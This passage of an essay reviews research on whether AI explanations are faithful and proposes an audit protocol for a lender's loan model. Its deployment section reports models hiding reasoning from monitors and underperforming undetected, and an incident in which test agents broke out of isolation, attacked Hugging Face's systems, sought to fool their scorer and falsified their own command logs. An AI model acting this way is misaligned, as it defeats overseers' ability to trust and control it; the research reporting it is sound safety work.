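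In a user study, 45 healthcare workers answered questions about a diabetes model, half of them with TalkToModel and half with a conventional dashboard. Of the questions they completed, they got 91.8% right with TalkToModel and 66.1% with the dashboard. The questions were about what the tools report, such as whether glucose is more important than age for a particular prediction. The result is therefore good evidence that conversation makes explanations easier to read, but it does not show whether the attributions were faithful.

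Easier reading may not lead to better decisions either. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025) had 306 people judge ten loan applications. Participants first decided alone, then received advice from a model with 70% accuracy and could change their minds. One group saw only the advice. The other four could also consult the same five explanation tools through different interfaces. The table gives group averages:

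| Interface | Kept a correct decision when the advice was wrong | Switched from a wrong decision when the advice was right | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanations | 57% | 35% | 62% |
| Dashboard | 29% | 50% | 65% |
| Scripted chat | 23% | 60% | 67% |
| Scripted chat about the user's own reasons | 26% | 52% | 64% |
| Chat with a GPT-4 agent | 11% | 48% | 63% |

Every group with explanations was more likely to abandon a correct decision, and the GPT-4 group was significantly worse than the dashboard group. Final accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, and all of them were less accurate than the model alone.

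In their abstract, He and colleagues report that conversation improved users' understanding, but they found no support for this hypothesis when they tested it. On their objective measure of understanding, the GPT-4 group did significantly worse than the other groups that received explanations. That measure compares the three features users named as most important to their *own* decisions with SHAP's ranking for the model. Someone who understood the model but disagreed with it would score badly.

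He and colleagues suggest that the explanations gave people an illusion of understanding. They base this on a correlation between how much people felt they understood and how much they over-relied on the advice. The comparison with GPT-4 was not part of the preregistered study, and each person had few chances to resist wrong advice because only three of the ten pieces were wrong. They did not test whether GPT-4's replies matched the tools' output, so the study can't show whether unfaithful wording contributed to the over-reliance.

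### Reasons that contradict the evidence

Other researchers have measured how accurately language models rewrite technical explanations. In *How good is my story?* (2024), one language model turns a table of SHAP scores into a short story about a prediction. A second language model extracts the rank, direction of effect and value that the story implies for each feature. Software then compares these with the table. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) adds a correction step, in which the language model that wrote the story receives a list of the mismatches.

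*Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) scores stories in the same three ways and describes a common error, the *plausible falsehood*. In a set of German credit applications, having no checking account had a favourable SHAP score, which sounds wrong, and the language models often gave it as a reason for refusal. Across all datasets, 86% of the models' errors about the direction of an effect involved presenting a favourable feature as a reason for an unfavourable decision. The paper suggests that the language model's expectations override the table, or that it misstates the facts to justify the decision. Readers would probably find the false explanation more convincing than the true one.

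These checks compare the story only with the table. *How good is my story?* acknowledges that a story matching the table is faithful to the model only if the table is too. SHAP gives income the same score in the earlier models *f* and *g*, although a small pay rise helps the applicant under *f* and hurts them under *g*. A story could therefore match the table perfectly and still mislead the applicant about the effect of a pay rise.

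### Testing each claim on the model

Kim and colleagues designed Faithful Agentic XAI (FAX) to test an explanation's claims on the model itself. A language model chooses explanation tools, runs them and writes a draft. It then checks the draft in four steps:

1. Split the draft into claims small enough to test separately.
2. Trace the support for each claim, which may be a direct run of the model, a less reliable method such as SHAP, or only the language model's general knowledge.
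3. For each claim that needs a test, plan a change to the input that should alter the model's behaviour if the claim is true.
4. Make the change, run the model and compare its behaviour with the prediction.

Kim and colleagues illustrate this with Crafter, where players gather materials, make tools and fight monsters. A draft explanation might claim that a game-playing model made a stone pickaxe because it wanted to gather iron. This sounds sensible, since a player needs a stone pickaxe to mine iron. To test it, FAX can remove the iron from the game state and run the model again:

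| Result of the test | Verdict | Treatment in the final explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The model still makes the pickaxe | Refuted | Remove or rewrite the claim |
| The model does something else | Corroborated | Keep the claim |
| The edit fails or the result is ambiguous | Inconclusive | Omit the claim or express uncertainty |

FAX allows up to three such tests per claim. It can also search for a counterfactual input, which it accepts only after a run confirms that the model's action changes. Kim and colleagues call both tools "inherently faithful" because they show what the model did.

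That description is accurate for a statement such as "with no iron in view, the model still makes a pickaxe". Inferring the model's reason from that statement is less reliable. The model receives a map of only nine by seven squares, so it may be preparing to mine iron that it hasn't reached yet. Two reasons may also each be enough for the action, like debt and missed payments in the earlier loan example, so that removing either one alone doesn't change what the model does. FAX could therefore reject a true claim about the model's reason.

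A false claim can also pass the test. An edit that removes the iron from the map has to put something else in its place, and if the model then changes its action, the replacement may be the cause. Kim and colleagues recognise that an edit can change several things at once and would mark such tests inconclusive, but only if the language model detects the problem.

### Results in Crafter

To test whether this checking helps, Kim and colleagues trained three models to play Crafter with different rewards. *Diamond Seeker* earned more for achievements related to diamonds, *Item Hoarder* earned more for a larger inventory, and *Pacifist* lost reward for attacking monsters. Two of these models can take the same action in the same situation for different reasons, so general knowledge of the game isn't enough to explain the choice.

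The benchmark has 41 scenarios, each consisting of a model, a game state and a question. The questions cover why the model did something, what it plans to do, whether it would act differently in another situation, and when it would take a certain action, such as sleeping. For each explanation, a language model proposes five changes to the game state and uses the explanation to predict what the game-playing model would do after each change. The faithfulness score is the share of these predictions that match what the game-playing model does.

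| Method | Faithfulness | Fluency | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dashboard of tool results | 0.20 | 0.26 | – |
| Language model without tools | 0.14 | 0.99 | 506 |
| Language model using tools freely | 0.18 | 0.99 | 5,958 |
| FAX without the checking steps | 0.17 | 0.99 | 14,855 |
| FAX | 0.46 | 0.97 | 38,663 |

Without the checks, having access to explanation tools was hardly better than relying on general knowledge. The text was fluent either way, so readers could not have judged its accuracy by how well it was written. FAX's faithfulness score was more than double that of the next-best method, but over half of the predictions made from its explanations were still wrong. It did best on "why" questions (0.54) and worst on questions about when the model would take an action (0.35). The checks also multiplied token use by 2.6.

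Kim and colleagues also tried a version in which the language model reflected on its draft and rewrote it without testing anything, since any second look might improve a draft. In a separate run, they scored this version and rescored the unrevised drafts and FAX. FAX scored 0.40, while the reflected and unrevised drafts both scored 0.18. FAX did better than reflection in 34 of the 41 scenarios and worse in four. Reflection alone therefore seems to be of little use here, which makes sense because it gives the language model no new information about the game-playing model.

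The 41 scenarios combine ten questions with 14 game states from three episodes of play, so many of them share a question or a game state. The confidence interval for FAX's advantage over reflection, 0.16 to 0.28, is probably too narrow because it was calculated as if the scenarios were independent.

### What the faithfulness score rewards

The faithfulness score may also favour FAX for reasons that have little to do with understanding the model. Suppose a FAX explanation reports that the model still made a pickaxe after the iron was removed. The language model that scores the explanation can propose the same edit and correctly predict the same action. This rewards FAX for reporting a result it has already observed. Kim and colleagues give such copied predictions only 0.3 of the usual weight in their tests on tabular data, but they describe no similar discount for Crafter.

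FAX's explanations may also convey that many edits don't change the game-playing model's action. If the model usually keeps its original action, predicting no change every time would score well. Kim and colleagues don't report how well this strategy does in Crafter, so it is unclear how much of FAX's lead remains after allowing for it.

Another difficulty is that each explanation generates its own test, so a cautious explanation can lead to easier predictions than an ambitious one, and FAX is instructed to give a conservative final answer. Kim and colleagues score informativeness separately, and FAX scores 0.90, as high as any other method. But the language model that gives this score is told to ignore whether the explanation is correct, so a confident but false rule can get full marks. The bacon-sandwich study has a similar gap between precision and generality.

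The scores also depend on the language model that makes the predictions. The main evaluator, Qwen3-32B, also wrote the explanations. With the smaller Qwen3-8B, FAX's score fell to 0.28, compared with 0.17 for the dashboard and 0.16 for FAX without the checks. FAX's lead over the dashboard shrank from 0.26 to 0.11.

A fairer comparison would test every method on the same edits, chosen without reference to any explanation, and exclude edits that FAX had already tried. The existing results support the narrower claim that explanations that include the results of experiments on a model help another language model predict some of its actions.

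### When general knowledge looks like faithfulness

The results were very different when Kim and colleagues explained classifiers trained on three familiar tabular datasets to predict diabetes, reoffending (using the COMPAS dataset) and credit risk. The evaluator again derived five predictions from each explanation, but now only had to predict whether an edit would raise or lower the model's estimated probability, so guessing would score about 0.5.

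A language model scored 0.74 without access to the classifier or the dataset description that FAX received. FAX scored 0.70, and 0.71 without the checks, so testing the claims made almost no difference. Anyone who knows that high glucose is a sign of diabetes can write an explanation that predicts how a normal diabetes classifier will respond, without examining that classifier.

Kim and colleagues then removed the most important feature from each dataset, trained new classifiers and repeated the test:

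| Dataset | Feature removed | No access, before | No access, after | FAX, before | FAX, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | Glucose | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| COMPAS | Number of prior crimes | 0.78 | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| German Credit | Loan amount | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Average of the rows | | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

The paper's tables list the average without access after the change as 0.60, but their three rows average 0.63. Both figures are below FAX's 0.71, so the two methods switch order whichever figure is correct.

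The effect was uneven across datasets, which the average does not show. General knowledge failed badly on COMPAS but worked better on diabetes after glucose was removed. The new diabetes classifier presumably still responded to body mass and age as most people would expect. Removing one feature is therefore an unreliable way to make a classifier unusual. With only 12 questions per dataset, some of the variation may also be noise.

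*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) found the same confusion in methods that describe a model's activations in words. One language model reads a text, and a second receives the first model's activations and answers questions about them. For example, the text may mention a country and the question may ask for its currency. The answer is supposed to reveal what the first model was representing.

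Li and colleagues compared two such methods with a language model that received the original text but not the activations. With Llama 3.1 8B, the methods averaged 64% and 38% correct, and the text-only model also scored 64%. With Ministral 8B, the methods scored 61% and 27%, and the text-only model scored 68%. Anyone who knows the country's currency can answer such questions without knowing what happened inside the other model.

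Li and colleagues trained a model to reconstruct the input text from Llama's activations and gave the reconstruction to an ordinary language model, which again answered about 64% of the questions correctly. In further experiments, they gave the describing model knowledge that the target model lacked. The describing model tended to answer from its own knowledge, fluently describing facts that the target did not know.

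Both studies show why a faithfulness test needs a baseline explanation written without access to the model. An explanation demonstrates knowledge of a particular model only to the extent that it does better than this baseline. FAX beat the baseline by 0.32 in Crafter, subject to the doubts about scoring, but fell short of it by 0.04 on the original tabular classifiers. The swapped explanations in the study by Mayne and colleagues served much the same purpose as the baseline, and they provided most of the benefit of the originals.

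### What claim-by-claim checks miss

Checking the claims in a draft does not reveal what the draft leaves out. If an explanation of a loan decision mentions debt but not religion, FAX will test whether debt matters and approve the claim if it does, but it will not test whether religion matters. The benchmark has the same gap because its predictions also come from the claims in the explanation.

Even a draft that did mention religion would be hard to check with a few runs. In the audit of Claude Sonnet 4, only an estimated 14% of application pairs received different decisions. If FAX removed the sentence about religion from one application and ran the model once, there would be about a six in seven chance of getting the same decision. In that case, FAX would count the claim as refuted, even though religion shifts decisions across the whole set. Testing for a bias this small takes many applications,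 as it did in the audit.

FAX also requires permission to run the model and a way to make sensible edits to its inputs. In Crafter, the editing tool offers 104 named features, such as the contents of a map square or the amount of wood in the inventory. A free-text loan application has no such list, and Kim and colleagues note that experts would have to define valid edits for each new domain. The applicant usually can't run the lender's model, so they depend on the lender or an auditor to do the checking.

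Kim and colleagues did not test FAX on people. Language models wrote the explanations, made the predictions and rated the fluency. Hong and Roth's participants gained far less from free-text explanations than language models did, so better predictions by Qwen don't establish that a person would understand the game-playing model. Kim and colleagues also warn that the word "verified" may lead users to trust an explanation too much. This concern is serious because participants in the loan study by He and colleagues often abandoned correct decisions after consulting explanations, even though none were labelled as verified.

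### Whether readability must cost accuracy

In *Evolving Explanations*, Mayrhuber, Hu and Winkler (2026) tested the common assumption that an explanation loses accuracy as it becomes easier to read. They used symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits a set of data. The resulting models are short formulas, so it is possible to check a description of the whole model.

A language model describes the formula in words, starting with a request for the simplest description. A second copy of the language model reads the description and tries to write down the formula. Software compares the two formulas on 200 random inputs, and the description passes if the largest difference is at most 2% of the standard deviation of the outcome. If it fails, the first model writes a more detailed one. Mayrhuber and colleagues did this 250 times, with these results (the numbers of runs are calculated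 from their percentages):

| What the prompt asks for | Runs that first passed at this level |
|---|---|
| Overall trend | 10 |
| Each term and the direction of its effect | 133 |
| Relative size of the effects | 33 |
| Curves and interactions between terms | 23 |
| Full mathematical account of each term | 11 |
| Never passed | 40 |

Of the runs, 84% produced a description that passed, and 57.2% did so at one of the two simplest levels. Descriptions of a formula that multiplies two inputs passed every time. The lowest pass rate, 62%, was for a dataset whose formulas had 12 to 17 components. Some formulas fitted their data very poorly, yet 90% of their descriptions passed, as they should, because a description can be faithful to a bad model.

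The high pass rate at the second level is suspicious, however. "The outcome rises with body mass and with blood pressure" gives each term and its direction, but it fits both 3*x* + 2*y* and 2*x* + 3*y*. Nobody could recover the right formula to within 2% from that sentence, so many of the passing descriptions must have included the numbers. The levels are defined by what the prompt asked for, and the descriptions may have been much more mathematical than requested.

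If the second language model's first formula was wrong, it received a correction prompt containing that formula and a diagnosis of the size of the error, then tried again. An ordinary reader wouldn't have this help. Most successful runs passed on the first attempt, but in the others some of the information came from comparing the answer with the original formula. The study shows that ordinary sentences can contain enough information to reproduce a small formula, but it does not establish that the descriptions were readable, because no people took part.

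Nobody has shown the same for a large model. The theorem that a simpler surrogate must be wrong somewhere means that a short description can't reproduce everything such a model does, but it doesn't rule out a short, accurate answer to one question. In Crafter, testing the claims raised faithfulness from 0.17 to 0.46 and lowered fluency by only 0.02, so most of the inaccuracy in the untested drafts wasn't necessary for fluent prose.

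Plain wording can make an explanation easier to check, provided the explanation makes a definite claim. Anyone with access to the model can test "The model would have approved this application if the monthly debt payments had been $200 lower" with a single run, or several if the model's answers vary. "Your debt was too high" is just as readable, but a tester must first decide how much to lower the debt and whether to change anything else.

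## Evidence from deployment and the design of an open-world test

### What developers report

When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, it had no viable dedicated evaluations of whether the model's reasoning was faithful, according to the *System Card* (2025), the report of test results published with the model. Its best earlier evaluations, such as the hint tests by Yanda Chen and colleagues, no longer gave meaningful results because they relied on subtle kinds of misbehaviour that recent models rarely show.

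Anthropic still expected the reasoning to be faithful enough to be useful for safety. Its reviewers read a significant part of the data from late in training and found no case where the reasoning was clearly misleading about what the model did next. But such a review can only catch reasoning that conflicts with something else in the transcript, and the earlier loan model's remarks about debt did not. Anthropic makes a similar point about biases elsewhere in the card, describing responses that "look acceptable in isolation but reveal patterns when viewed collectively".

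To search for such patterns, Anthropic gave automated investigators 31 starting instructions and encouraged them to rerun conversations with small changes. In one conversation, a fictional user claimed that 10% of Americans were deficient in vitamin D, and the model put the figure at 25–40%. When the user claimed 70%, the model gave 5–25%. Either reply could seem reasonable alone, but together they suggest that the model's figure depended on the claim it was correcting. The investigators could follow up on what they found, though their instructions directed them towards subjects such as politics and the model's preference for itself.

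For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, Anthropic had a language model read 1,000 randomly chosen transcripts of dangerous-capability tests for signs of refusal or deliberate underperformance. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, says this assumes that a model is unlikely to underperform on purpose without ever mentioning it, and he doubts that this will stay true. The check therefore assumes that the reasoning is at least partly faithful and does not test whether it is. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an outside critique of a later card, likewise objects that reading a chain of thought misses any reasoning the model does not write down. It adds that most of the evaluating models came from the same family as the model under test, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions.

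OpenAI has reported a decline in *monitorability*, how well someone can detect misbehaviour by reading a model's reasoning. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released that September, the model has more control over its chain of thought than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could underperform undetected and sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI found no evidence of hidden messages in ordinary-looking text. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model's system card as calling the decrease "substantial".

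Most of these findings come from tests in which people told the model to hide something. They show what the model can leave out of its reasoning, but not how often it leaves out a cause in normal use. OpenAI also reports that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. If those flags depended partly on reading the reasoning, some of the drop could come from less revealing reasoning rather than better behaviour, and the overview does not separate the two. OpenAI concludes that developers need auditing methods that go beyond the chain of thought.

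### Explaining a failure that nobody planned

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 700 agents took part. They were supposed to be isolated from one another but had found a way to exchange messages. OpenAI invited two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to investigate. Their findings are in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

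The investigators spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and unedited reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. They also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the investigators had AI agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading.

To work out why agents had joined the attack, these AI analysts tagged the reasoning of the 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could receive several tags.

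| Reason found in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the program that scored its task, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target of its task | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The AI analysts classified learning about the scorer as the main motive for about 60% of the agents. METR did not have time to check these classifications in detail. The figure of 97 is also hard to interpret without a comparison group. Agents had been looking for ways to fool the scorer for days before the attack, so those that did not take part may have expressed the same interest. Few such agents were available for comparison, because over 90% of the 533 agents already active on the message board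 joined the attack.

The agents' behaviour is better evidence that the stated motive was real. They wrote in their reasoning that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any answer they had obtained improperly. OpenAI ran no such check. The agents had already worked out answers that would have passed, but they kept searching for ways to make those answers look legitimate. That effort makes sense if the mistaken belief was driving their behaviour, in which case their reasoning was faithful even though it was wrong about the scorer.

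Comparing reasoning with behaviour requires accurate records of the behaviour. METR traced 100 randomly chosen messages back to the transcripts and estimated that the agents in its dataset had produced well over 95% of the relevant messages. But in about 7% of the transcripts, an agent had falsified part of the record of its own commands. All the cases METR found were small and obvious tests of the technique. The automated search that found them missed at least one other case, and METR could not rule out subtler falsification.

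The AI analysts were another source of error. One left a large amount of data out of a draft figure, and another invented differences between two datasets. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents whose transcripts they were reading. In one case, an agent had disguised a malicious change with an innocent description, and the analyst's summary did not make the deception clear. A second analyst reviewed the case for METR and suggested that the first might have *overstated* the problem. About 5% of the agents in the attack were themselves running on GPT-5.6 Sol, and METR could not rule out that its analysts had deliberately misled it.

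The investigators could not run experiments on the main model, an internal research model used by about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident. METR thinks the agents looked for ways to cheat partly because many of the tasks were impossible to complete as instructed. Testing that explanation would require giving the same model solvable tasks and seeing whether it still cheated. Training is another possible cause. One OpenAI researcher noted that the agents had learned to collaborate in certain settings, which could explain why they followed each other's requests, regardless of the reasons they wrote down.

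The agreed scope excluded the effects of training. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants full investigations to cover whether misbehaviour can be traced to particular training runs, which could take weeks or months.

### Open-world tests of capability

Researchers can also plan an evaluation in the real world without fixing everything that may happen in it. Kapoor and colleagues describe open-world evaluations of capability along five dimensions:

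- The AI system works in a real setting, with live services or users.
- The task would take a person days or weeks.
- There are only one or a few tasks.
- People may help with obstacles that have nothing to do with the ability under test.
- The findings come mainly from a close reading of the logs, rather than an average score.

An evaluation doesn't have to meet all five. In their first trial, Kapoor and colleagues asked an agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 to build a simple breathing-exercise app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent built and submitted the app in about 45 minutes, and Apple approved it ten days later. The trial cost about $1,000. Building and submitting the app cost $25, and nearly all the rest was spent on repeatedly checking whether Apple had replied.

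People had to step in five times, but only once because of a shortcoming in the agent, which had lost track of its login details. According to the logs, the agent also made up a phone number for Apple's review form. No one could have learned this from Apple's approval alone.

Kapoor and colleagues make six recommendations for such evaluations, and all of them can be adapted to explanations:

| Recommendation | Equivalent in a test of explanations |
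|---|---|
| State what the test measures | Decide whether "high debt" means that debt was enough for a refusal or that the refusal depended on it |
| Document human help | Record when anyone clarifies or interprets an explanation |
| Analyse and release logs | Keep every input, explanation, edit and output so that others can rescore them |
| Monitor the test as it runs | Look for faulty edits and unexpected kinds of input |
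| Do dry runs | Try the edits and the scoring rule on cases outside the sample |
| Report the cost | Give separate costs for finding an influence and confirming it |

The statistical approach is harder to adapt. One published app shows that an agent can publish an app, and one confirmed unfaithful explanation shows that a method can fail. But a lender also needs to know how *often* it fails, which a handful of hand-picked cases can't establish. Kapoor and colleagues accept that their evaluations are hard to reproduce and can't reliably rank AI systems, because results may vary more between runs of one agent than between different agents. These limits are acceptable in an early warning about a new capability, but they would be a serious problem for someone choosing between two explanation methods.

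Kapoor and colleagues also told the agent that it was being evaluated. They argue that this matters little for a capability test, because an agent that succeeds must have the ability. The argument doesn't extend to explanations, because a model that detects a test may explain itself more carefully than usual. In tests for harmful behaviour, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was much more likely than earlier models to consider that it was being tested. Explanations for an open-world test should therefore come from the model's ordinary work.

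### A protocol for loan decisions

The following protocol is a synthesis. Its components come from separate studies, none of which tested the whole combination.

| Step | Sources of the components |
|---|---|
| 1. Define what counts as a failure | Kapoor and colleagues; Shanklin and colleagues on rival meanings of a reason; Karvonen and colleagues for thresholds |
| 2. Sample fresh cases from use | Karvonen and colleagues' use of real conversations; Jacovi and Goldberg on faithfulness in different regions |
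| 3. Record explanations and their implications before testing | *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, in which observers inferred what each explanation implied |
| 4. Have independent teams search for unlisted influences | METR's outside investigators; Arcuschin and colleagues' automated search; Sheshadri and colleagues' blind audits |
| 5. Confirm each influence by intervention | Arcuschin and colleagues' paired inputs; Anthropic's control prompts |
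| 6. Add probes chosen without sight of the explanation | Mayne and colleagues' related inputs; a response to the gap in Kim and colleagues' checks |
| 7. Report misses, false alarms, abstentions and estimated coverage | Mohammad and colleagues on abstention; standard sampling statistics |

Suppose a lender's language model decides 20,000 written applications a month and gives up to three reasons for each approval or refusal. A stated reason for refusal counts as real if removing that fact from the application leads to approval, or if adding it to an otherwise acceptable version leads to refusal. Without the second condition, "high debt" would fail whenever missed payments alone were enough for refusal, because removing the debt would not change the decision. The rule is reversed for approvals.

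The model's answers vary, so the testers run each version of an application 30 times. Following Karvonen and colleagues, they count a change of at least 50 percentage points in the approval rate as an effect, 15 points or less as no effect, and anything in between as unclear. They measure smaller biases across many applications in step 5.

After the lender has finalized the model and the explanation method, the testers draw 300 applications at random from the month's decisions. A new branch that handles 1% of applications would contribute only about three, so the testers draw another 100 from that branch and report those results separately.

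The testers then lock the explanations the model gave when it made the decisions. Before anyone reruns the model, two reviewers turn each reason into a testable prediction. For example, "your debt was too high" might become "the model would approve this application if monthly debt payments were 30% of income". Without this step, a tester could choose whichever interpretation fits the result. If the reviewers can't agree on what a reason implies, the testers label it too vague to test.

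Two outside teams now search separately for influences that the explanations seldom cite, using applications that are not in the sample. One team could ask language models to suggest influences, while the other reads applications and examines the model's activations. Any language models the teams use should come from different developers, to reduce the risk of shared assumptions. The testers also give each team copies of the model with and without planted faults, in random order, to measure how often the team misses a fault or reports one that isn't there.

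Suppose the teams suggest 40 influences. For each one, the testers write two versions of each of 2,000 further applications. When the versions differ only in formality, the model approves only the formal version in 140 pairs and only the informal version in 60. Formal writing therefore raises the approval rate by 80/2,000, or four percentage points. By McNemar's test, a difference this large would be very unlikely to arise by chance, even after correcting for testing 40 influences.

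The testers run another 2,000 pairs that differ only in an irrelevant detail, such as the format of a date, to count how many decisions change anyway. Anthropic used a comparable control to test whether its models favoured themselves when judging benchmark scores or poems. It repeated the questions with code names in place of the models' names, to hide which entry belonged to the model doing the judging.

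For the last set of tests, someone who has not seen the explanations writes ten changed versions of each of the 300 applications. Some include details from other real applications. Others separate facts that usually occur together, such as high debt and missed payments. Observers predict the model's decisions with and without seeing its explanations. The testers also score two baselines, one that always predicts no change and one that uses an explanation written without access to the model.

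### Misses, false alarms and abstentions

The testers check every stated reason in the 300 explanations, along with every influence that step 5 confirmed. The invented results are:

| Result | Applications |
|---|---|
| Stated reasons were real and no omission was found | 228 |
| Miss: the explanation omitted something that changed the decision | 24 |
| False alarm: the explanation gave a reason that had no effect | 18 |
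| Abstention: a reason was too vague to test, or an effect was unclear | 30 |

At least 42 of the 300 explanations (14%) failed. If all 30 abstentions were also failures, the rate would be 24%. Excluding the abstentions gives 42/270, or 15.6%, but this assumes that vague explanations fail as often as clear ones. With sampling error included, the plausible range is about 10% to 29%.

The bias towards formal writing needs its own line in the results, because an average effect of four points will rarely move a single application by 50 points. About 80 of the 200 flipped pairs (40%) remain after subtracting the number expected by chance. If the model's explanations mention writing style in only 3% of the flips, they usually omit this influence when it matters.

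### Estimating what the search missed

The number of misses is a minimum, because the testers can only check whether explanations omit influences that somebody has found. The overlap between the two teams' findings gives a rough idea of how many influences remain unfound. Suppose step 5 confirmed 12 of the first team's suggestions and 10 of the second team's, including 6 that both teams made, for a total of 16 different influences. The first team found 6 of the second team's 10, or 60%. If it also found 60% of all the influences, there are 12/0.6 = 20 in total, and the two teams together found 80% of them. Ecologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to estimate the size of animal populations.

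The formula overestimates coverage when some influences are much easier to find than others. Suppose there are 30 influences, of which 10 are obvious and 20 obscure. Each team has a 90% chance of finding each obvious one and a 10% chance of finding each obscure one. Each team finds 11 influences on average, including 8.3 that both find. The formula then gives a total of 11²/8.3 = 14.6 and a coverage of 94%, but the teams have found only 13.7 of the 30, or 46%. Giving the teams different methods helps only if the influences that are obscure to one team are easier for the other to find.

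The changed applications from step 6 provide a second check. Suppose 600 of the 3,000 reliably change the model's decision. In each of these, the testers reverse every change that involves a stated reason or one of the 16 confirmed influences, and keep the rest. Suppose the original decision returns in 510 cases, which means the known influences were needed to change it. In the other 90, or 15%, the remaining edits were enough to change the decision. The teams can investigate these 90 cases, sort them into types, and use a Good-Turing estimate to judge how likely the next unexplained case is to be of a new type.

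Neither method can detect an influence that no team suggested and no edit changed, so the testers should report coverage only as an estimate for the search and edits they used.

### Cost, privacy and changing inputs

Running the model would not be the main expense. The example needs about 560,000 runs:

| Purpose | Runs |
|---|---|
| Testing reasons and influences on 400 applications (24 versions each, 30 runs per version) | 288,000 |
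| Confirming 40 influences, with one control | 164,000 |
| Changed applications from step 6 | 90,000 |
| Reversing known influences in 600 of them | 18,000 |

At an assumed price of one cent per run, this comes to $5,600. The reviewers are likely to cost more. If each takes ten minutes to interpret an explanation, the two together need about 133 hours for 400 explanations. The cost of the search depends on how much material there is to examine. METR estimates that in six days it used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided for free.

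Loan applications contain personal information, so the lender can't simply publish the logs as Kapoor and colleagues recommend. It could let outside teams work on its premises, as OpenAI did, and publish the scoring code, the types of edit and the totals. OpenAI had the right to remove non-public information from METR's report, and METR opened the report by stating that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions except where noted. A similar statement would help readers judge the lender's published results, though they would still have to trust the investigators.

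Removing applicants' names before the test would protect privacy, but it could hide a bias, because a name may signal gender or ethnicity. Invented applications avoid the problem and are safe to publish, but they contain only what their writers thought to include.

The results cover one version of the model and one month's applications. Kapoor and colleagues face a similar difficulty because the information their agents can find online keeps growing, so a trial repeated a year later would run under different conditions. A lender can at least keep a working copy of the model, which METR did not have. It can then test each new version on a fixed set of old applications to see whether the model's explanations have changed, and test a fresh sample every month to see whether new kinds of application cause more failures.

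A monthly sample of 100 has a margin of error of about seven percentage points at a failure rate of 14%, so it would probably reveal a rise to 30% but not to 18%. Once the lender starts adjusting its explanations to do well on the old applications, those applications become a closed test set, and only the fresh samples can show how often explanations fail in use.
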